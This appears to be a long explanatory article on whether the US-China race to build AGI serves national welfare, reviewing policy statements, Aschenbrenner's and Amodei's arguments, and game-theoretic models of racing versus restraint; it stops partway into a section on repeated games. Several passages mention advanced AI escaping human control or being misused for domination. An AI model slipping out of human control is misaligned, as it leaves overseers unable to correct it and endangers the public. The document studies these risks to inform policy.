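# Whether racing to develop advanced AI serves national security and welfare

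## What does it mean to race for advanced AI?

The AI race is the competition among states and companies to develop the most capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Most writing on it concerns the United States and China. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted by QOSHE, reports that as of January 2026 the American firms OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built the most capable general models, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were catching up. It also reports that US companies controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and Chinese companies around 10 percent. The leading developers change places on the leaderboards every month, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson. Behind the two leading states come the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South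 Korea. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calls them "middle AI powers" that hope to gain an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain, such as chips or energy, and so depend less on the United States and China.

In November 2026 President Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States led the world in AI and would accept no global rules that might stifle it. China's president, Xi Jinping, had argued in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (Daily Jagran, 2026) reports both speeches. Both governments want to be strong in AI, but whether either is racing depends on what "racing" means.

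### Racing, and the thing raced for

Racing means acting mainly to reach a level of AI capability before rivals, and accepting less caution to do so. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, and adds that a racing state avoids rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, expressed this attitude when he ordered AI into a range of military systems. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson), meaning systems that do not quite do what people intend.

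A country can spend heavily on AI, and even want to stay ahead, without racing in this sense. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, told GZERO Media that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first (*The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*). His plan becomes racing only if the country must cut corners to build the lead.

The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary in how much they require. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require performance on most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent people. A year earlier, two of them had set a stricter standard: competence in all cognitive domains, from mathematics to literature, and the ability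 to pursue complex goals alone over long periods. A government racing to build AGI could face years of competition under a strict definition, but under a loose one the race may already be over, and a few researchers do maintain that AGI has arrived. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though Rendall and colleagues add that estimates have fallen quickly since and that many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

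Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might come soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research could help build its own successors, which would do the research better still. Researchers call this feedback an intelligence explosion. In official American usage, however, the term has also meant AI in general since 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump's claim in Shenzhen to lead the world in superintelligence was a claim to lead in AI. The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one. Even a simple federal program for sorting documents could therefore now count officially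 as super intelligence. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), points out that scientists reserve the term for systems that surpass people at every conceivable task, and that today's models fall well short of it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so which models count changes with each major release. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* (heise online) reports that, under a US order of June 2026, three government bodies are to write a classified test that the National Security Agency will use to decide which new models qualify as frontier models.

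A country's lead in AI is how much earlier its best models arrive than comparable models elsewhere. People often give it as a single number of months, which hides the fact that the number depends on how the models are compared. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country leads on, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would lead to military domination, and why accounts of the race omit manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

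Advocates of racing answer his question about domination with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority that would let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the supposed route in three steps: AGI automates most labour, large numbers of AI systems working together then speed up science and economic growth, and the resulting massive economic and technological superiority becomes a military one. Each step is open to dispute, but without some such chain it is hard to see why being a few months early should matter so much.

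### From industrial plan to dispute over slowing down

In July 2017 China's State Council published a development plan for AI with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2030 target was to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation. American politicians soon began to speak of a race, and in a 2020 report the House Committee on Armed Services recommended that the United States focus on winning it. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that speakers at that time seldom made clear whether they meant a contest for world domination or ordinary economic competition.

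In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Around Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published a message to the new president: "America Must Win the AI War." *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, describes that message as part of a wider campaign by technology companies.

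The Trump administration adopted the language of a race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which is titled "Winning the Race" and opens with the claim that the United States is racing for global dominance, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In November 2025 Trump signed an order that launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and described the country as being in a "decisive race", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*.

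In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he did not ask the United States to drop out of the race. In Bauschard's reading, Amodei holds that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and also that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control. Bauschard thinks the two positions contradict each other. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump from the same days: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that he signed the renaming order later that month, and that technology executives signed a separate accord with the White House. By November, Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, was warning that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. *Urgent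 Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams) records the demands for a halt that followed.

### Five contests under one name

Much of the disagreement about who is winning comes from people measuring different things. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, and think that the American position is solid in none of them. (Colin Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden.)

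The race to innovate, or the sprint to AGI, is the one most people have in mind. The authors think American companies have a narrow lead in it, thanks partly to export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to a rival. They want Washington to enforce those controls, guard the laboratories against espionage, and make sure developers have enough computing power, energy and talent. But they doubt that the first-mover advantage, what a country gains by developing a technology first, will matter much once capable models become easy to obtain.

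The country with the best AI model can still fall behind in the race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence services. Kahl and Mitre complain that American security agencies lack early access to new models and buy slowly, while the Chinese state requires civilian firms to work with the military.

The third race is economic and concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, public services and armed forces. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* argues that the greatest long-term benefits will go to countries that bring an invention into classrooms, factories and start-ups, regardless of whose models score highest on tests. Analysts disagree about who leads in diffusion. Kahl and Mitre point to China's industrial robots and its "dark factories", which run around the clock without workers. A Foreign Affairs article that Minval Politika summarises in *Скрытое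 преимущество США в сфере ИИ* ("The hidden US advantage in AI") reports that American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and that small Chinese hospitals that tried DeepSeek's model had no systems to collect the data it needed. Both accounts can be right, since one describes factories and the other office software, and neither measures the whole economy.

The contest to supply the world with AI covers chips, data centres, data and technical standards. David Sacks, as Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined success by market share: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that’s winning." Kahl and Mitre worry that market forces direct American investment to rich partner countries, leaving much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to cheaper but adequate Chinese systems.

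A move that helps in one of these contests can hurt in another. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. The argument for the sale, according to QOSHE's essay, was that it would earn revenue for American firms and keep Chinese customers on American standards. But it also gives Chinese developers more of the computing power they lack. A politician who promises only to "win the AI race" could therefore support or oppose the sale.

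Kahl and Mitre's last race is the race to the bottom, in which both countries cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind. To avoid it, they recommend crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with Beijing, perhaps starting with an exchange of information on AI incidents. This race fits awkwardly in the list because nobody is trying to win it. It is better understood as a harmful result of running the other races too fast. Of the remaining four, only the sprint to AGI is a race in the strict sense, where the whole point is to arrive first. An army or an economy gains from using AI well, and can often do so with a model that someone else built first.

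### Whether there is a finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue against calling AI competition a race, because it has no end point. The Action Plan compares it to the space race, but that contest had a clear goal in the Moon landing. Military AI keeps accumulating, and knowledge of how to build it spreads through published papers, open releases, researchers who change employers and, very probably, espionage. Sometimes showing that a method works is enough to help competitors reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, without disclosing the method. Competitors now knew that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released a model of the same kind.

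They conclude that a country could win such a race permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They want officials to tell the public if that is the aim. They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that outsiders find hard to copy.

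Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share the intuition that a race needs a goal (nobody speaks of a GDP race), but they think the racers have one, which is a decisive strategic advantage. They can see no other finish line. Without it, losing would also be far less frightening, because a country that comes second could catch up. Pointing out that a race needs a goal therefore cannot refute someone who expects superintelligence to deliver world domination. Arbel and Tokson answer that person with a forecast. They expect diminishing returns when AI improves itself, and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity that would let the second country close the gap. Their argument already looks strong for trade and ordinary military competition. They may well be right about superintelligence too, but that depends on facts about self-improving AI that nobody has yet established.

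### Ahead of the rival, or better off

A country has three interests at stake in the AI race: safety from attack and coercion, prosperity, and its political order at home. Trump's January 2025 executive order, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists similar goals, committing the government to "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The political order is at stake because advocates of racing fear what an authoritarian victor would do to free elections elsewhere, and because a democracy might damage its own institutions while trying to win.

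That order treats dominance as a means, but Arbel and Tokson read the Action Plan as making it the primary goal. This shift replaces an absolute standard (whether Americans are safer and richer than they would otherwise have been) with a relative one (whether they are ahead of China).

A country can pull ahead of its rival while its own people become worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Countries A and B each start with a welfare of 100, counting both income and safety. If both develop AI with care, each gains 10 and ends at 110. If they race instead and A finishes first, A gains 12 and B gains 4, but each also spends 8 on defending itself against the other and loses 10 to accidents and cyberattacks that more careful work would have prevented. A ends at 94 and B at 86. A's leaders can claim victory because A is 8 points ahead, but its people are 6 points worse off than when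 they started and 16 points worse off than if neither country had raced.

Relative position still matters where it lets one state coerce another. Suppose that B would race whatever A did and that, if B won, it could extract concessions worth 30 from a careful A. Then A gets 80 if it is careful and 94 if it races, so racing looks better.

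## Why do advocates say racing serves the nation?

Advocates of racing believe that the United States is in country A's position. They expect China to race whatever Washington does, and they think a Chinese victory would cost Americans far more than the accidents and expense of a hurried race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the case most fully in 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, break the view down into four premises:

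- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage.
- Other states are already racing to AGI, or probably will.

The argument for racing depends on all four of its premises. A country can take its time if AGI is decades away or nobody else is racing. It can catch up after coming second if AGI brings no decisive advantage, and it can bear losing if the winner would leave everyone else alone.

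### How soon AGI might arrive

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. He meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, his company, Anthropic, said comparable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

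Companies that sell AI have reasons to predict great things of it, but some of their critics expect AGI just as soon. When people expect AGI is a poor guide to whether they favor racing, as two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) illustrate. Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and he thinks unrestrained competition invites disaster. Sarah Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, but she wants faster development.

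The case for racing depends partly on how advocates define AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations*, which includes the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project, defines it as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This is close to superintelligence. Such a demanding definition makes it more plausible that AGI would bring military domination, but less plausible that it will arrive soon. Advocates who make both claims need to use the same definition for each.

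### From a short lead to domination

Aschenbrenner argues that a decisive military advantage would begin with automated research. Billions of AI scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, would work on weapons day and night and make a century of military progress in less than ten years. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence would then become a lead of decades in weapons.

He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead measured in decades. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, which he estimates put it 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

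He thinks superintelligence would defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He adds that a lead of a few months could suffice if AI improves itself fast enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list such an intelligence explosion among the supporting arguments for racing because it would make both an early AGI and a decisive lead more likely.

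The Gulf War shows what better weapons do once an army has fielded them, but not that a lead in AI models would get them fielded in time. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of months has almost no military value. Other critics doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power, or that a leader could stop rivals from copying or stealing its models. These objections all challenge the premise that a lead in AI would bring a decisive advantage. The case for racing depends most on that premise, because without it there is no point at which anyone has won.

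### Why it matters who wins

Aschenbrenner fears that an authoritarian victory could produce a dictatorship that never ends. Dictators have always had to rely on soldiers and police who might turn on them. With superintelligence, a ruler could replace them with obedient robots, watch every citizen for dissent and remove the risk of a coup or an uprising. The ruler could also impose his will on other countries. Aschenbrenner says he does not know which values are right, so he wants to protect competition and the correction of mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would end.

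Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but sees no strong reason why it should favour democracy or peace, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore thinks democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy. He thinks even its worst adversaries would eventually do better to accept this offer than to keep competing. He hopes democracies would gain a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, but thinks even a temporary one would be worth having.

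The premise that the winner's identity is crucial faces two objections. The first is that AI could be misused within the winning country. Obedient robots would serve an American president as readily as a Chinese one, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse of a perfectly controllable AGI by one person or a small group as a catastrophic risk. The second is that nobody may end up in control of the AI. When Axios (2025) asked the commissioner Michael Kuiken about that danger, he acknowledged that there were risks to confront but said he would rather the US government had the capability: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." His answer compared American with Chinese control, but the question was about AI that neither country controls.

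In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), Mark Beall, who used to work at the Pentagon, distinguishes between two races. He wants the United States to dominate the commercial and military competition with China. But he argues that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won with China—only survived", because neither country knows how to build such a system and reliably steer it, and he wants a treaty for that race.

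### The expectation that China will race

In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that China could compete in a race to AGI if its leaders "woke up" to it, though he did not claim that it was already racing. China seemed able to make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough. In ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and power may limit the largest data centres more than chips do. It could also steal the key algorithms, or the finished models, from poorly guarded American laboratories. He expected Beijing to want AGI as soon as it understood what being behind would mean.

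The Commission sees racing as prudent. Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence services to report that China was ahead. The Commission asked Congress for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the top priority rating in the defence supply system. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, told Axios that complacency worried him more than weak regulation.

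This cautious reasoning leads to racing regardless of the evidence about China, and Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the Commission's evidence "threadbare". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that acting on the assumption that China will race could make it true, because an American race could convince China that it must race too. Proposals for agreements or deterrence also target this assumption, since they try to change what China does.

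Many objections to racing do not dispute the four premises. Critics who warn of war, accidents and harm to society at home argue that these dangers may outweigh the benefits of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting all four premises for the sake of argument, and still find the added risk of catastrophe a strong reason against racing. Critics who doubt the developers question an assumption that the list leaves out, that the nation wins when an American company does.

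### Earlier benefits and better safety research

Some advocates argue for speed for reasons that have little to do with China. If AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, every year of delay does harm. Amodei thinks that powerful AI could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology, such as gene editing and mRNA vaccines, at least tenfold, though experiments on living cells and trials on patients would still take time. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20 percent a year. But a patient gains from a new drug whichever country's laboratory finds it, provided that the country sells or shares it, so this argument supports fast progress but gives little reason for any particular country to be first.

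Advocates also argue that alignment research depends on stronger models. Researchers who study weak models often cannot tell whether their results will hold for much stronger ones. Strong models could also do some of the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher with human-level ability and use it to align more powerful systems, although it disbanded the team in charge in 2024. If safety research can advance only as fast as the models do, slowing the models also slows safety research, and a race is less harmful than it seems. This reasoning applies only to technical problems, since a better model will not by itself produce a treaty or keep AGI away from criminals.

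### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argues that racing makes caution possible, because a country can be cautious only if it has a comfortable lead. At a dangerous moment in an intelligence explosion, it might want to stop for six months, or move much of its computing power from building stronger models to making them safe. With a two-year lead, it could do that and still be 18 months ahead. If it led by only two months, the same pause would put it four months behind, and he expects it would not dare to stop.

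He sees little hope in a treaty made while the race is close. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so a country that cheated could gain little. With superintelligence, a secret programme's lead of a few months could be decisive. He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a deal in which the United States would leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

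This is probably advocates' best argument, because it gives people who worry about losing control a reason of their own to want an American lead. Buchanan's plan to build a lead and then put safety first has the same structure. So does Amodei's position of September 2026. As Kumari (2026) summarises it in *AI slow down*, American companies should slow their work, but by no more than their lead over China allows.

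The plan requires a large lead, but estimates collected by The Cipher Brief put the best openly available Chinese models only three to seven months behind. The plan also requires a government willing to stop while its rival catches up. A country that has cut corners to build its lead will already have run some of the risks the lead was supposed to help it avoid. China would also have to wait for the offer, though Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first.

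### Kreps's case for speed

Kreps defends speed on different grounds. She thinks the dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are or what they intend. Moving faster would shorten that period and leave less time for a fatal misjudgement. Her argument builds on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Inspectors can count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in code, data and private computing centres.

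She also expects AGI itself to calm crises. She imagines governments using it to forecast how sanctions would hurt the country imposing them, or how an adversary would interpret a blockade. Rival governments would keep their own systems but could agree on common methods for testing and comparing forecasts. If the forecasts agreed even roughly, the governments would be less likely to misread each other.

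Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. She also suggests tracking computing power and energy use. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. A state that reveals its progress loses out if its rival hides its own, and China might prefer secrecy. A real race would strengthen the temptation to hide, because each side would want to keep its best ideas from the other. Her argument therefore supports fast, visible development, which is different from racing.

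Her historical example also poses a problem for her argument. She points to the years 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The atomic bomb already existed throughout that time, so if AGI followed the same pattern, its arrival could begin the dangerous period instead of ending it.

### The weaker claim: staying ahead in general

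Many people who say that America must win only want it to remain the technological leader, and their case does not depend on gaining a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner distinguishes between the two goals. He thinks it is highly desirable, but not strictly necessary, for democracies to lead in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, because a country that falls behind in one such technology can compensate elsewhere.

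The Commission supports its proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI with a broader claim about the benefits of leading in technology. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the proposal, argues that whoever leads in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power and collect economic benefits far into the century. This is a good reason to invest in AI, chips and biotechnology, but a much weaker reason for a crash programme to build AGI first.

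Official statements under Trump also mix the two. The AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race, but the benefits it promises come from having the largest AI ecosystem and setting the world's standards. As Kreps points out, the plan also supports open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, including developers in China. That policy helps spread American technology, but it makes little sense for a country trying to reach AGI alone. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins sounds like a belief in decisive advantage, but his only reason for rejecting a slowdown was that the United States had to keep its lead over China. The intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026, reported by The Cipher Brief, called China the most capable competitor in AI and said that it aims to displace the United States as world leader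 by 2030, a goal it could reach without building AGI.

*US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026), which covers a June hearing, reports that the modest claim has support from both parties in Congress. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the claim concrete by comparing Chinese open-weight models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. American firms now use Chinese models widely for the same reasons, and the Homeland Security Committee fears that they will come to depend on them.

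This argument for leading is easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's because it relies on something that has already happened once. The remedy would be an American open-weight model good and cheap enough for those firms to choose, and better checks on the models they already use. Reaching AGI first would not necessarily provide either. A lead in frontier models also would not secure every kind of technological leadership. The Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a working-group paper, warns that China gathers valuable industrial data by using AI throughout its factories, and that even successful controls on the chips for training large models may not stop this. The objections to the modest claim are therefore about whether the economic gains go to the country that develops AI or to the one that uses it best.

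## When is racing the rational choice for a state?

China and the United States may each decide whether to race partly by guessing what the other will do, though advocates of racing mostly treat China's conduct as given. Game theory studies decisions like these, where each side's result depends on the other's choice. It can show which beliefs about gains and risks would make racing sensible, but it cannot predict what the two governments will do.

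### The RAND model

Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply it to two identical countries, one of which will build AGI first. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to race, which means spending less effort on reducing risks.

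The first country to build AGI gains a total of A from developing and using it. The second gains B from adopting what the first has built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other still has a chance x of being first, but x is less than one half. If either country races, both suffer an expected harm c, whichever is first. This harm comes from losing control of AGI, from people using it to make weapons, and from conflict between great powers.

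Suppose that the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it races, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first figure from the second shows that racing pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the value of the extra chance of winning. Racing raises the chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B. The right side is the danger that racing creates.

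If the rival races, the country bears c whatever it does, so c drops out of the comparison. Racing is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever it is better to be first than second. So in this model, a country should always race if its rival does.

If the inequality holds, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint would give them the same even chance without the cost, but neither has a reason to hold back. If c is larger than the left side, they are in a trust dilemma, in which each races only if the other does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

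To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.3. Racing then adds 0.2 to the chance of winning a prize worth an extra 60, so the threshold for c is 12. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a cost below the threshold and a cost above it.

| Choices | Formula | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 |
| The country races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 77 | 62 |
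| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 65 | 50 |
| Only the rival races | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 53 | 38 |

When c is 5, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives it 77 and holding back gives it 70. If the rival races, racing gives it 65 and holding back gives it 53. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 65 when they could have had 70. When c is 20, racing against a restrained rival gives the country only 62, so it will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. Without that trust it will still race, because against a racing rival it gets 50 by racing and 38 by holding back.

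If a catastrophe would destroy everything each country could expect from AGI, a value of 70, then c reaches the threshold of 12 when racing adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. That figure would be lower for anyone who thinks extinction is worse than losing the benefits of AGI. Since x cannot fall below zero, the threshold can never exceed half of A − B, which is 30 here. A government that expects c to exceed 30 therefore has no reason to start a race, however much speed helps.

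### When a second racer adds to the danger

The rule that a country should always race against a racer depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Suppose the second racer adds a risk that lowers each country's payoff by a further d. With the same invented numbers, a country facing a racer now gets 70 − c − d if it joins the race and 58 − c if it stays out, so it should stay out if d is more than 12. For example, if c is 20 and d is 15, joining brings 35 and staying out brings 38, so restraint is best whatever the rival does.

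If c is only 5 and d is 15, the game becomes chicken. Each country wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what. If every racer adds the same risk, so that c equals d, the trust dilemma disappears. A country should then always race if that risk is below 12 and never race if it is above 12.

How the risks combine therefore matters as much as their size. If two laboratories are hurrying, either could cause an accident, which suggests that d is substantial. But if the danger comes mainly from the first AGI, joining the race may change only who builds it.

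*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this second possibility. It builds on the RAND model but lets one country be ahead of the other, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk of catastrophe. In the model, a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. Pausing can still be the best response to a rival that races, because the country that pauses may win anyway, with no risk of catastrophe if it does.

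For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, where research is fairly predictable, their formulas give two thresholds. If the rival pauses, pausing is better than racing when losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the rival races, pausing is better only when losing control would be at least about nine times as bad. Between these two values, the countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each is better off pausing if the other pauses and racing if the other races. If one country is far ahead, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because that is its only chance of winning.

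The 15 percent is a rough estimate based on surveys of researchers. In the formulas, one country still wins even if both pause, so the formulas describe slower development better than the moratorium on superintelligence that the paper discusses. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. The paper's result still shows that a selfish state could prefer to pause even while its rival raced, if it thought the danger was great enough.

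### How much trust restraint requires

In a trust dilemma, a government has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. In the RAND example, restraint is the better choice if that probability is greater than the threshold, 12, divided by c. The probability must be above 60 percent if c is 20, but only above 30 percent if c is 40. If c is 5, it would have to be above 100 percent, so racing is the better choice however much the government trusts its rival, and the countries face a prisoner's dilemma instead.

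Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. In that case, they argue, rivals would have strong reasons to attack the project, losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, and whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. In RAND's terms, the military power that makes A − B large also makes c large.

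They illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is even an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They therefore believe that verification, or checking that other states keep an agreement, could be "far from perfect" and still work.

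But the threshold is low because of the payoffs they chose. If a decisive advantage doubled A − B in the RAND example from 60 to 120, the threshold would also double, to 24. Katzke and Futerman's argument needs the cost to grow enough to stay above the threshold, which depends on the dangers themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that a small change in payoffs can also change the type of game. They represent the advocates' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. Swapping the 3 and the 4 turns it into a trust dilemma.

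Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state concerned only with its own survival would build superintelligence. The United States is about to build it and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. It considers that outcome just as bad as losing control, whether or not China can control its system. It therefore prefers the 10 percent risk, although that is a risk to all of humanity. But an agreement that reduced China's chance of building superintelligence to 5 percent would make restraint the safer choice, even for a state that cared only about its own survival.

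### States that care only about being ahead

A government may care more about its lead over a rival than about how well its own country does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models such a government by measuring a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that slows down to make its AI safer immediately becomes less secure if its rival does not slow down, so both states cut their alignment work to the bare minimum.

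The same thing happens in the RAND model if a state counts only the difference between its payoff and its rival's. The cost c falls equally on both countries, so it cancels out and racing is always the rational choice.

States can also end up racing when each expects a negative return, because letting the other go first would be even worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this situation the "suicide region". In the RAND example, this happens if c is 80. Each country gets −10 if both race, but −22 if it alone holds back.

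According to the paper, voluntary pauses are unlikely to help because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In the RAND example, though, the payoffs already favour mutual restraint, which would give each country 70, while racing alone would give it only 2. A pause would hold as long as each country thought the other at least 15 percent likely to keep to it, so the countries would need to change only their expectations of each other.

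### Repeated choices and the threat of retaliation

Governments can change course over time, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in each round, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in that round and ends the game. In rounds without AGI, each country earns an interim return from ordinary AI progress.

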